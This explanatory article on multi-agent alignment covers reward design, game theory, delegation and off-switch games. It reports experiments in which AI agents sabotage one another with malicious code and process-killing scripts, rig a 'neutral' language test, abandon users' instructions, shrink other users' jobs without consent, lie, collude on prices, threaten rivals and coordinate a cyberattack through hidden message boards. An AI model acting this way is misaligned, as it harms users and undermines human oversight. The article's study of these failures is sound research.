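# Multi-agent alignment: reward design when AI systems shape each other's training

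## Background: learning agents, rewards and games

Multi-agent alignment is the problem of making AI systems behave as people intend when several of them learn together or take part in one another's training. A developer working with a single system chooses what to reward, trains the system and checks whether it behaves as intended. With several systems, the same reward can produce different behaviour, because the results of each system's actions depend on the others, which are also changing. The subject draws on reinforcement learning, in which machines learn by trial and error, and on game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on other parties' choices.

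A *learning agent* is an AI system that is still being trained while it acts. Its *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, that it uses to choose actions. The *reward* is the number that training pushes the agent to increase. The *principal* is the person or organisation the agent should act for. A policy that earns a high reward may still serve the principal badly, because the reward is only a developer's attempt to express the principal's wishes as a number.

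### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning runs in a loop. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel, 2026) describes this loop first for one agent and then for multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL). In the single-agent case, the agent observes the state of its environment. Its policy gives each possible action a probability, and the agent uses these probabilities to choose one. The environment moves to a new state and returns a reward. A learning algorithm then adjusts the policy, and the loop repeats. The algorithm tries to raise the total reward over a whole episode, such as one game or one task, so an action that earns no immediate reward can still be worth taking.

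*An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses the example of a chess policy that receives 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 otherwise. After a win, the algorithm makes the policy's moves more likely, and after a loss it makes them less likely. This is crude because a won game may contain blunders, which the algorithm reinforces along with the good moves. But blunders turn up more often in lost games, so the algorithm's errors tend to cancel over many games.

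The REINFORCE algorithm, which Ronald Williams published in 1992, puts the same idea into a formula:

θ ← θ + α · G · ∇ log π(a|s)

Here θ stands for the network's adjustable weights, π(a|s) for the probability of action a in state s, and G for the total reward that followed the action. The last factor, ∇ log π(a|s), is the direction to move the weights to make the action more likely, and α sets the size of the step. A larger positive G increases the action's probability more, while a negative G reduces it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) compares this to ordinary learning from labelled examples, where the labels are the agent's own past actions, each weighted by its result.

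If every reward is positive, this rule makes every action the agent tries more likely, and only the differences in reward size distinguish good actions from bad ones. Developers therefore subtract a baseline, an estimate of the expected reward in that state, and scale the update by the difference. This removes much of the noise without changing the average direction of learning.

For language models the baseline used to come from a second network, often about as large as the model itself. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper substitute, group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model makes several attempts at the same question, and their average reward is the baseline. Each attempt receives the score

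(its reward − the group's mean reward) ÷ the group's standard deviation

and training makes attempts with positive scores more likely. The Chinese company DeepSeek then applied the method on a large scale, as it describes in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Its model DeepSeek-R1-Zero produced 16 answers to each question, and fixed rules checked whether the final answer was right. Over the course of training, the model's accuracy on the AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

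Suppose that 4 of the 16 answers are right and earn 1, while the rest earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right answer scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If only one answer is right, it scores about +3.87, so training reinforces a rare success much more strongly. If all 16 earn the same, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. *RePO* (2025) identifies this weakness for tasks that are too easy or too hard. Because the scores are purely relative, an answer that is poor by any outside standard still gains probability if the model's other attempts were worse.

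### Two agents and one table of rewards

A second agent's action can affect the first agent's reward. In the *prisoner's dilemma*, agents A and B simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect. The first number in each cell is A's reward and the second is B's.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

An agent's *best response* is the policy that earns it the most, given the other agents' policies. If B cooperates with probability p, A expects 3p from cooperating and 5p + (1 − p), or 1 + 4p, from defecting. Defecting earns A 1 + p more, so A's best response is to defect whatever p is. The game is symmetric, so the same is true for B.

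A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of policies in which no agent can gain by changing its own policy alone. Mutual defection qualifies: an agent that switches to cooperation drops from 1 to 0. Mutual cooperation does not, because either agent could move from 3 to 5 by defecting. So the only equilibrium of this game leaves both agents with 1 when both could have had 3. (This is for a single round. When the same agents meet again and again with no known last round, and can react to what happened earlier, cooperative equilibria can exist as well.)

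Reinforcement learning easily leads both agents to mutual defection. If each starts with an even chance of cooperating, its average reward is 1.5 when it cooperates and 3 when it defects, against an overall average of 2.25, so training makes defection more likely for both. Defection continues to have the higher average reward at every later stage. Both agents' average reward therefore falls from 2.25 towards 1, even though both learning algorithms are working correctly and each update moves an agent towards the action with the higher reward.

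How far such trouble can go depends on how the agents' rewards relate. In a *common-interest game*, all agents receive the same reward, so whatever helps one helps all. An example is two robots that share a single score for the items they collect. In a *zero-sum game*, such as chess or rock-paper-scissors, the rewards always add up to zero, so one side's gain is the other's loss. All other games are *mixed-motive games*, in which interests partly agree and partly conflict. The prisoner's dilemma is an example. Its cells add up to 6, 5, 5 and 2, so the agents share an interest in avoiding the last cell, but they have opposed interests in who gets the reward of 5. These labels describe the rewards, so a developer who changes the rewards for the same actions may change the kind of game.

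Most real tasks last longer than one move. The standard model for them is the stochastic game, or Markov game, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953. In each state, the agents' joint action determines the next state and each agent's reward. The table above is the smallest case, with one state and one step.

### When the other agent is learning too

Suppose that B cooperates half the time and never changes, while A cooperates with probability 0.9. Weighting the four cells by their probabilities gives B an average reward of 0.45 × 3 + 0.45 × 5 + 0.05 × 0 + 0.05 × 1 = 3.65. If training then lowers A's probability of cooperating to 0.1, B's average falls to 0.05 × 3 + 0.05 × 5 + 0.45 × 0 + 0.45 × 1 = 0.85, even though B's policy and the reward table have not changed. This is an example of *non-stationarity*, where an agent's environment changes because the other agents in it are learning. *Policy-Conditioned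 Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) makes the general point that an agent's expected return can change while the game and its own policy stay fixed.

In practice, old experience misleads the learner. Suppose B mostly cooperated in the early period, earning 2.7 each time on average, and mostly defected in the later one, earning 1.4. A learner that pools the two periods will conclude that cooperating earns more. But defecting would have earned B more in both periods, with 4.6 against 2.7 for cooperating in the early one and 1.4 against 0.3 in the later one. Comparing several attempts made against the same version of A avoids this mistake, though the result is only reliable until A's next update.

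In the prisoner's dilemma, the best response is the same whatever the other player does, but in other games it changes with the opponent's strategy. Maisonhaute and colleagues give the example of rock-paper-scissors, where paper is the best response to an opponent that always plays rock, but stops being so once the opponent learns. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (2017) calls this the "moving target problem".

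The proofs that single-agent methods converge assume a fixed environment, so they don't apply when other agents are also learning. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports that agents that treat the others as part of a fixed environment may fail to converge, but often perform acceptably in practice. In bad cases, according to *Dealing with Non-Stationarity in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), they can enter an endless cycle of adapting to one another.

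One concern for alignment is that a reward that passed its tests can stop working even if nobody changes it. Su, Sun and Yu (2026), in *The End of Reward Engineering*, suggest that a reward function might produce cooperation at iteration 1,000 and defection at iteration 2,000. They give this as an illustration and report no experiment, but the arithmetic above shows how it could happen.

### Three ways into another system's training

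In the game, B affects A's training because B is part of the world in which A acts. AI systems also affect one another's training by supplying rewards and data.

Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is a current example of influence through the *environment*. *Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes how one agent, the orchestrator, learns to split a task into parts and hand them to sub-agents, which run on fixed earlier versions of the model. The orchestrator receives their results as observations, much as it would receive a web page or a tool's output. Reinforcement learning updates only the orchestrator. Moonshot froze the sub-agents because training all the agents together is unstable and makes it unclear which agent deserves credit for a result. Freezing them gives the orchestrator a more stable environment to learn in, but it also prevents the sub-agents from learning to work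 better with the orchestrator. *DynaFlow* (2026), from October, also trains a main agent while keeping its sub-agents fixed.

The second route is the *reward*. Fixed rules can check a sum but not whether a reply to an open-ended request is helpful. For such requests, DeepSeek used an existing model, DeepSeek-V3, to compare pairs of answers. DeepSeek then used 66,000 of those comparisons to train a reward model, a network that outputs a score. The reward model's scores served as reward for DeepSeek-R1, so DeepSeek-V3's judgements influenced what DeepSeek-R1 learned.

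One model can also shape another's training through *data*. Before Kimi K2.5's reinforcement learning, Moonshot trained it to imitate answers written by the earlier models K2 and K2 Thinking and by several in-house models. Training a student model on a teacher model's outputs is called *distillation*. The teacher doesn't have to be running during the student's training, and the two models never have to interact.

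These routes can occur together. Kimi K2.5 combines all three, since Moonshot also uses AI evaluators to reward it on general tasks. *J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, August 2026) trains a Challenger that writes tasks, a Solver that answers them and a Judge that scores the answers, and all three models keep learning. The Challenger supplies the Solver's environment, the Judge supplies the reward for both, and answers from the Challenger and the Solver become the Judge's training data. *Co-training* means training two or more models so that each affects the other's reward or data.

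The rewards in *J-Zero* also show a developer choosing the type of game. The Solver's reward is the Judge's score, between 0 and 1. The Challenger's is 1 minus the Solver's average score, so a task on which the Solver averages 0.3 gives the Challenger 0.7. Alone, these rewards would always sum to 1, making the game strategically equivalent to a zero-sum game. But the Challenger is also penalized for repetitive or malformed tasks, so Chu and colleagues describe the contest as "adversarial but not strictly zero-sum". They train one model at a time and hold the other two fixed, so each model's learning problem stays the same during its own training phase but has changed by its next one. *Multi-Agent Evolve* (2025) lacks this separation because its proposer, solver and judge are roles of one network, so each update changes all three at once.

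### From board games to teams of language models

Much of the early work concerned ordinary games. Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program of the 1990s and DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo, which beat a world-class professional in 2016, both improved through *self-play*, learning by playing against copies of themselves. The reward in such games is the result, and nobody disputes that winning is the aim, so researchers could concentrate on whether the agents played well and whether their learning stabilized.

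Developers of language models came to the same questions by a different route. Zhang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, traces how they first rewarded single models according to human preferences, then according to the preferences of AI judges, then for answers that a program could check, and later for long tasks involving web browsing and other tools. Next came teams of such agents, which differ from older game-playing agents in ways that matter for reward design. They act and communicate in free text, whereas classical methods assumed a small set of moves and signals. They also have different roles, with one agent planning and another checking. The system can also learn how many agents to use, whereas classical methods fix the number in advance. Kimi K2.5's orchestrator, for example, can start up to 100 sub-agents.

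It is hard to say how much of this training companies do. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code both run several agents in parallel, but Zhang, whose survey goes up to May 2026, found no public statement of whether either company uses reinforcement learning to train the coordination itself. Kimi is the clearest published case of a company doing so. The standard of success has clearly changed. A Go program only has to win, while a team of agents writing software or researching a question has a principal who wants something from the team as a whole. Maisonhaute and colleagues point out that no single agent's reward can measure that, since raising one agent's reward may lower another's.

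## What it means for a group of AI systems to be aligned

When several agents act for people, *group alignment* in the full sense requires that each agent serves its own principal, that the agents work well together, and that the joint outcome is good for everyone it affects, including people who have no agent of their own. Each condition can hold or fail separately. In a pricing experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), agents running rival businesses agreed on minimum prices. Each agent served its seller and they cooperated smoothly, but customers bear the cost of such a deal.

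### Delegation games

*Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) formalizes the first two conditions. In a *delegation game*, each principal acts only through one agent. One table lists each agent's payoff for every combination of actions, and another lists each principal's. A *control* failure occurs when an agent doesn't act on its principal's preferences. A *cooperation* failure occurs when the agents miss an outcome that would be better for them overall.

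In an example from Sourbut and colleagues, two self-driving cars each choose between a motorway and a beachfront road. The motorway is worth 6 to a car and the beachfront 2, but congestion reduces the value to each car by 3 if both take the motorway and by 2 if both take the beachfront. Each car does better on the motorway whatever the other does, getting 3 rather than 2 if the other car is also there and 6 rather than 0 if the other is on the beachfront. So both take the motorway and get 3 each, which is a cooperation failure because splitting up would have given them an average of 4. If the first car's passenger would have preferred the sea view, there is also a control failure.

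Either kind of failure can come from wrong preferences or from a lack of skill, which gives four measures, each running from 0 to 1:

| | Alignment | Capability |
|---|---|---|
| **Control** | how closely an agent's preferences match its principal's | how much of the reward within its reach an agent secures, given what the others do |
| **Cooperation** | how closely the agents' preferences match one another's | how far the agents get from their worst equilibrium towards their best joint outcome |

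Doubling all of an agent's rewards doesn't change what it prefers, so Sourbut and colleagues first shift and rescale the rewards of agent and principal to a common size. Individual alignment is 1 − d/2, where d is the distance between the rescaled rewards, and it ranges from 0 for opposite preferences to 1 for identical ones. In the earlier example of the cars, the only equilibrium averages 3 and the best outcome averages 4, so a pair of fully rational cars that averaged 3.5 would have a collective capability of 0.5.

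Two agents can share their principals' preferences exactly and still leave both principals with almost nothing. Consider a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation gives each principal 1 and mutual defection gives each 0.01, while a lone defector's principal gets 1.01 and the other gets 0. If each agent has exactly its principal's preferences, both defect, as in any prisoner's dilemma, and each principal gets 0.01 instead of 1. Sourbut and colleagues prove that the loss can come arbitrarily close to the whole range of possible welfare.

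Giving the agents similar preferences doesn't rule this out. In the traveller's dilemma, which the economist Kaushik Basu devised, two players each name a whole number from 2 to 100. If the numbers match, both receive that amount. Otherwise both receive the lower number, plus 2 for the player who named it and minus 2 for the other. Their rewards never differ by more than 4, so they agree almost entirely about which outcomes are good. But if both name the same number above 2, either player gains by going one lower, and the only equilibrium is for both to name 2. Sourbut and colleagues prove more generally that as the number of possible actions grows, collective alignment can approach 1 while the loss approaches its maximum.

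The size of the rewards matters too. Suppose one plan is worth 2 to Ann and nothing to Ben, and another is worth nothing to Ann and 3 to Ben. If the developer of Ann's agent doubled its rewards, agents that maximize their combined reward will choose Ann's plan, by 4 to 3. Both agents rank the plans as their principals do, and they cooperate perfectly. The outcome is efficient, in that neither person can gain without the other losing, but Ben's plan would have given the two people a higher total, 3 instead of 2.

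Sourbut and colleagues also derive an upper bound on what the principals lose. If the agents are perfectly aligned with their principals and fully rational, and their rewards are on the principals' own scale, it reduces to

loss in average welfare ≤ (1 − C) × (w\* − w₀)

where C is collective capability, w\* the best average the agents could reach and w₀ the average in their worst equilibrium. Estimating C is the hard part. In simulated games, alignment was far easier to infer from observed outcomes than capability was, and watching agents only on their own reveals nothing about how well they would cooperate. A developer who tests agents one at a time is therefore missing half of the table.

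### From each agent to the group

It is tempting to argue that a group must be aligned if each of its members is. Written out, the argument needs four premises:

1. Each agent does what its principal wants when it works alone.
2. It goes on doing so among other agents.
3. If every agent does what its principal wants, the principals as a group get the best result available.
4. What is best for the principals is good for everyone else affected.

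Ordinary alignment research tries to make the opening premise true, so we assume it here. The prisoner's dilemma above shows that serving each principal separately can fail to serve them all together, and the price agreement shows that serving all the principals can fail to serve everyone else. These counterexamples don't show how often real agents fail in these ways. Finding that out takes experiments, as does finding out whether agents that behave well alone also behave well when working with others.

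### Responsibility in a team

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams running on the same model, for five of Anthropic's Claude models. One task was to write a program that decides which of 100 intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost at most $1,000 per patient on average. No program can do both, because catching 95% of the 28 sepsis cases means treating at least 27 patients at $4,000 each. Discharging the other 73 costs $500 each, which brings the average to at least $1,445. The agent or team writing the program therefore has to choose between safety and cost.

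Each team had a project manager, which split the work into eight modules, and eight coders, which could not message one another. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agents' programs. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, a news recommender that had to balance views against misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points, while the other models' gaps ranged from 12 to 17. So neither a model's capability nor its result on another task predicts how a team of its copies will behave.

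Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to *diffusion of responsibility*, the tendency, known from studies of human bystanders, to leave a problem to someone else. They used another model to record from the transcripts whether any agent tested the complete program, noticed harm to patients and tried to fix it. Averaged over the models, single agents outscored teams by 24 points. Among runs that matched on those three behaviours, the difference was 4 points and no longer statistically significant. This is a correlation, and the labelling model had access to each run's outcome, which may have biased its labels even though it had to quote evidence. On the news task, the three behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7.

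Several obvious remedies did not reliably work, including code review, review with a safety checklist and a group chat. The approach that worked best was for the manager to write a safety specification for everyone and also name one coder as safety lead, with authority to change any file. The lead restored testing and fixing. The specification seems to have made the coders more cautious in their own modules, since the three behaviours explain only 6% of its effect.

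None of the coders disobeyed, and each kept to its module, which is usually what a developer wants. Srinivasan and colleagues measure the gap against the single agent's behaviour. A program that misses more cases is also cheaper, so the teams made a different trade-off from the one the same model makes alone. The task treats missed sepsis as fatal, so it is hard to see the teams' trade-off as the better one.

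### Accepting correction alone and together

An agent is *corrigible* if it lets people correct it or switch it off. In the off-switch game, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2017, an agent can act at once, wait for a human's decision, or switch itself off. If the agent is unsure whether the action would do good, waiting is useful because the human can stop a harmful action. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) extended the idea to some simple two-agent games, in which greater uncertainty typically made an agent more likely to ask the human.

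*The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) examines whether agents that would each wait when alone also wait when together. It defines a group as corrigible if all agents waiting is an equilibrium and if, in every equilibrium without randomized choices, each agent does at least as well by waiting as by acting or switching itself off.

Their example has two agents, each in charge of one advertising campaign, and one marketing manager. Each agent expects its own campaign to earn 0.48 if it runs alone and the other's to lose 0.48. If both run, the budget split makes the joint profit 0.4 times the first campaign's plus 0.6 times the second's. The manager knows the true profits but sometimes picks the worse option. These are the resulting expectations, with agent 1's first in each cell:

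| | Agent 2 acts | Agent 2 waits | Agent 2 switches off |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 acts** | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| **Agent 1 waits** | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| **Agent 1 switches off** | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

If the other agent is off, each agent prefers waiting (0.49) to acting (0.48). If both are waiting, agent 1 can raise its payoff from 0.39 to 0.41 by acting. Agent 2 then does better by acting too (0.10 against 0.03), and agent 1 has no reason to go back to waiting, which would lower its payoff from −0.10 to −0.18. Both acting is the only equilibrium without randomized choices, and by their own estimates both agents are worse off there than if both had waited.

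The agents have a reason to act rather than wait, because waiting leaves the manager free to run only the other campaign, which the waiting agent expects to lose money. Everyone receives the same real profit, so their interests don't conflict, but they have different beliefs about what is profitable. The problem also depends on human error, because if the manager always chose the most profitable option, waiting would never be worse than acting.

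The example is less delicate than its margin of 0.01 makes it look. An agent working alone waits if the size of its expected gain or loss, |μ|, is at most σ²/2β, where σ² is the variance of its estimate and β is the size of the manager's errors. Here σ and β are both 1, so the limit is 0.5, and 0.48 is just below it. When agent 2 acts, agent 1 has to consider what its own campaign adds, which is 0.4 times the difference between the two campaigns' profits. This added profit has an expected value of 0.384 and a variance of 0.32. The limit therefore falls to 0.16, and agent 1 is now well above it.

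If the profits were added together, agent 1's campaign would add the same amount whatever agent 2 did, and agents that wait when acting alone would also wait when acting together. Agrawal and colleagues prove this for additive payoffs, and report group failures under many other ways of combining payoffs. Their agents choose simultaneously, cannot communicate and have fixed beliefs, so the result shows that group failures can happen but not how often they would.

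In an earlier version of the paper, Agrawal and colleagues imagine a starker case with two principals, in which two nations' cyber-defence agents face a crisis. Each nation gets 6 if both agents wait for approval and 3 if both act without it. If only one agent acts, its nation gets 4 and the other gets 2. Each agent does best by matching the other, so expecting the other to act is reason enough to act.

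### Three agents, one program

In an experiment published in August 2026, Anthropic tested this problem on working agents by giving them incompatible goals. Each of three copies of one Claude model had orders to rewrite the same Python program in a different language. At first, none knew that the others existed. Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times per model, for four hours each time.

Agents on every model soon treated the others' changes as deliberate obstruction and began sabotaging each other. They disabled one another's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly killed rival processes, and planted malicious code disguised as another agent's. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. With the newer Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, although in some of them one agent first locked the others out and later let them back in. Anthropic concludes that more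 capable models aren't necessarily better at coordinating and can resort to force faster.

The program could end up in only one language, so cooperation could not have given all three users what they asked for. An agent serving its user well would have stopped and asked. Some agents did call for a human after a truce. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents instead held a contest over which language performed best, and the Rust agent looked for tests that would seem neutral but favour Rust. The losers then abandoned their users' instructions under a rule the agents had negotiated themselves. That is better than malware, but the agents cooperated in a way that reduced their users' control.

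### Copies of one model

Those three agents were copies, and copies tend to act alike. In another of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents building a game gave their branch of the code the same name. When Anthropic asked each agent in a group to create something impressive, over half chose one of two projects, and those with similar projects had similar failures. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with communication, the agents settled on one strategy and all defected at the same moment.

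Agents that behave similarly tend to make the same mistakes together. If ten agents each have a 10% chance of making a certain error, the chance that all ten make it is one in ten billion if they are independent, but one in ten if they are copies that always act alike. Anthropic saw a similar problem when agents that shared a job queue with limited capacity, and had no way to coordinate, flooded it with automated requests. In one run, the queue accepted 117 jobs out of 2.4 million requests. Anthropic expects more variety in real-world use, where agents have different backgrounds and come from different developers, though still less than among people.

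Copies of a model that share one goal also don't always pool what they know. Anthropic asked groups of four agents to make a decision, such as whom to hire, and divided the facts so that the evidence all four had in common favored the wrong option. Mythos 5 groups chose correctly about 85% of the time and groups using the other models did so 17–36% of the time, while a single agent with all the facts came close to 100%.

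### One agent for each user

More often, agents' users want different but compatible things. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single *coordinator* serving all the users with a team of separate agents, one per user. It used 77 scenarios in four settings: researchers sharing a computing budget, programmers with too little time to test every fix before a release, patients seeking urgent appointments at a full clinic, and groups arranging a meal or a trip. The table shows the results for two Claude models when the separate agents could exchange messages. The clinic figures are the share of urgent patients who got an appointment in time without another patient losing theirs for good. The others are shares of the best achievable value.

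| | Opus 5, coordinator | Opus 5, separate agents | Sonnet 5, coordinator | Sonnet 5, separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Software release | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic | 84.3% | 70.5% | 74.2% | 65.3% |

For meals and trips, the coordinator honoured one user's special request about twice as often as the teams did, partly because it could see every request in one place. In the group bookings, the request had reached the agent placing the order in 94–99% of cases, but that agent had read it before ordering in only 47–67%. At the clinic, missing information didn't explain every failure. Among the patients that Opus 5's teams failed when the facts arrived piecemeal, at least one agent eventually had all the relevant facts in 80% of cases, but no agent booked the appointment. Communication could even hurt performance. On comparable clinic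 runs, Opus 5's agents scored 81.0% without direct messages and 69.5% with them.

The bystander problem returned as the groups sharing a computing budget grew from 4 to 16 agents, with the share of Sonnet 5 agents that took any action falling from 66% to 10%. Agents on the GPT and Qwen models had a different fault. They stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent 3.9 to 7.1 times per run, and the runs in which this happened usually scored higher. Because a good total score can hide bad treatment of individual users, the joint outcome needs a separate check.

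Separate agents don't have to do worse than a coordinator. Paliskara and colleagues told the clinic agents to insist on same-day appointments, act on relevant information from any caller and book before ending the call. Opus 5's teams then rose to 95.3%, well above the coordinator.

### Institutions and training

If groups fail although their members are individually sound, one answer is to change the arrangements around them. Anthropic points out that markets, courts and peer review change people's incentives so that misplaced trust comes to light, rather than making people better judges of the truth. Agents have no equivalent yet, since they enter a market with no reputation to lose and no court to appeal to. The experiments offer some support for this view, because two remedies helped without retraining a model. A safety lead helped the sepsis teams, and a rule that blocked group orders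 until the ordering agent had read its messages rescued 73% of Opus 5's failed runs, compared with 45.5% for simply trying again.

But such remedies don't work in every setting. A lead that set priorities helped agents share the computing budget better, while letting only a lead place group orders made almost no difference. Paliskara and colleagues add that shared workspaces often form without anyone who can appoint a lead, and they call for research on training agents to consider other agents and their users. Anthropic, too, wants both new institutions and training environments that put agents under social pressure.

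In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (2026), written for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Will Anderson argues that training already affects how AI agents behave toward each other. In one example, a simulated business competition, Claude lied, formed cartels and threatened rivals. Anthropic attributed this to training on business tasks and on resisting hostile agents, and the behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left that training out for Opus 4.8. OpenAI believes that training agents to work under an orchestrator made them more willing to defer to one another, and that this contributed to its agents using hidden message boards to coordinate a cyberattack.

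The experiments in *Aligning AI Teams* and *Worse Together*, and Anthropic's experiments on conflict and similarity, put already trained models in groups but didn't train them together. They show how behavior learned in earlier training plays out in a group. The theorems about delegation and off-switches also assume fixed preferences or beliefs. What agents would learn from interacting during training depends first on whose results each agent is rewarded for.

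## Whose results each agent is rewarded for

A developer training several agents can reward each one for its own results, for the group's results, for a mixture of the two, or for doing better than the others. In this section, an agent's *payoff* is how well things turn out for its principal, and the numbers in the prisoner's dilemma above are now payoffs. The developer may be unable to control these payoffs, but does decide how to turn them into rewards.

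### Four kinds of reward

An *individual reward* is the agent's own payoff. A *team reward* is the same for every agent, usually the group's total or average payoff. A *mixed reward* gives some weight to the agent's own payoff and some to the others'. A *relative reward* is the agent's payoff minus the other agent's, or minus the others' average in a larger group. The table shows agent A's reward under each scheme.

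| | Both cooperate | Only A cooperates | Only A defects | Both defect | A's best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Individual** | 3 | 0 | 5 | 1 | Defect |
| **Team (average)** | 3 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1 | Cooperate |
| **Mixed (30% on B's payoff)** | 3 | 1.5 | 3.5 | 1 | Do the opposite of B |
| **Relative** | 0 | −5 | 5 | 0 | Defect |

The team reward makes this a common-interest game in which both agents do best by cooperating. Under any team reward, the joint outcome with the highest total is always a Nash equilibrium, because no agent can raise the total by switching to a different action. But worse outcomes can be equilibria too. Suppose two robots each choose between a heavy crate and a small parcel. Lifting the crate takes both robots and is worth 4 to each. Each robot has its own parcel, which is worth 3 to it if carried. If both choose the crate, the total is 8. If both choose parcels,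 the total is 6, but a robot that switches to the crate alone lowers it to 3, so a team reward can leave both robots carrying parcels.

A shared reward doesn't show how much each agent contributed, and it leaves out effects on anyone outside the team. If the pricing agents of rival shops shared a reward, their best policy would be to fix high prices, because the reward wouldn't include customers' losses.

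### How much weight on the other agent

A mixed reward for the prisoner's dilemma can be written as

(1 − a) × own payoff + a × other agent's payoff

where a is a number from 0 to 1. If B cooperates, A's reward is 3 for cooperating and 5(1 − a) for defecting, so cooperating is better when a is above 0.4. If B defects, A's reward is 5a for cooperating and 1 for defecting, so cooperating is better when a is above 0.2. Giving both agents the same a therefore produces three different games:

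- Below 0.2, defecting is better whatever the other agent does, and both defect.
- Between 0.2 and 0.4, each agent does best by doing the opposite of the other.
- Above 0.4, cooperating is better whatever the other agent does, and both cooperate.

In the middle range, there are two equilibria without randomized choices. In each, one agent cooperates and the other defects, so one principal receives 5 and the other nothing. The average payoff is 2.5, compared with 1 for selfish agents. There is also an equilibrium in which each agent cooperates with probability 5a − 1. At a = 0.3, each agent cooperates half the time and each principal gets 2.25 on average. A developer who looks only at the average would see a large improvement at a = 0.3 and could miss that one agent is exploiting the other.

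The limit of 0.4 is high, since an agent with that weight counts the other agent's payoff two-thirds as much as its own. The limit also depends on the payoffs. If a lone defector got 4 instead of 5, both limits would be 0.25 and there would be no middle range. In a real task the developer rarely knows the payoffs this precisely, and recording one agent's payoffs on a larger scale would change the effect of any given weight.

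Another problem arises when different developers train the two agents. Suppose A's developer chooses a = 0.5 and B's developer chooses a = 0. B defects, and A's best response is to cooperate, which gives A a reward of 2.5 instead of 1. A's principal gets 0 and B's gets 5. If both developers choose 0.5, each principal gets 3, and if both choose 0, each gets 1. The choice between 0 and 0.5 has the same payoffs as the original prisoner's dilemma, with the developers as the players. Competing developers therefore each have a reason to leave out a mixed reward, even though it can work well when one developer sets it for every agent.

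### Rewards for doing better than the others

With a relative reward, mutual cooperation gives each agent 3 − 3 = 0 and mutual defection gives each 1 − 1 = 0. Each principal still gets 2 more from mutual cooperation than from mutual defection, but the subtraction removes that gain from the reward, so training doesn't optimize for it. The incentive to defect also grows. Defecting earns an agent between 1 and 2 more than cooperating under individual rewards, depending on what the other agent does, and always 5 more under relative rewards.

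Relative rewards also encourage an agent to harm both principals, as long as it harms the other one more. An action that lowers its own principal's payoff by 1 and the other principal's by 3 raises the agent's reward by 2. No agreement can raise every agent's reward, because relative rewards always sum to zero. In a group of three or more, though, some agents can gain by working together against the rest. If A and B each raise their payoffs by 2 while C's stays the same, A and B each gain 1 relative to the average of the others, and C loses 2.

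Relative rewards cause no problem in chess, where the principal wants only to win. They can even help outsiders, since two shops that each want to outsell the other have less reason to keep a price agreement. They become a problem when the principals would benefit from cooperation, or when agents can win by harming people whose losses nobody counts.

### Adding reward without changing the game

Developers also add reward to speed up learning. A football-playing agent that receives reward only for goals gets little feedback for most of the match, so a developer might add a bonus for moving the ball forward. Such *reward shaping* can accidentally change which policy is best. Suppose an agent receives a reward of 10 for a delivery that takes two steps, with a halfway point after the first. Each step's reward counts 0.9 times as much as the previous step's (this factor is the *discount factor*,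 γ), so delivering is worth 9. If the developer adds 4.5 for every arrival at the halfway point, delivering is worth 13.5, but walking back and forth between the start and the halfway point forever is worth about 23.7.

In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed how to avoid this for a single agent. The developer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its *potential*, with 0 for any state that ends the task. The extra reward for moving from state s to state s′ is

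F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

If the halfway point has a potential of 5 and the start has 0, reaching the halfway point adds a reward of 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. Walking back adds −5, discounted to −4.5 because it comes one step later, so the round trip earns nothing. Delivering also incurs the −5 and is still worth 9 in total, as it was without shaping.

Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2011), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, proved that the same form of shaping leaves the Nash equilibria unchanged when several agents learn, even if each has its own potential. Each state's potential is added when the agents arrive and subtracted when they leave. Only the starting state's potential remains, so agent i's total reward changes by −Φᵢ(s₀) whatever any agent does. An equilibrium depends on whether an agent could raise its total by changing its policy, and subtracting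 the same number from that agent's total under every policy does not affect this.

Lu and colleagues also proved a converse, that any extra reward that depends on the move between states but does not have this form will change the equilibria of some game. In their example, an agent chooses between a direct route and a detour, with payoffs so close that the wrong bonus reverses the choice.

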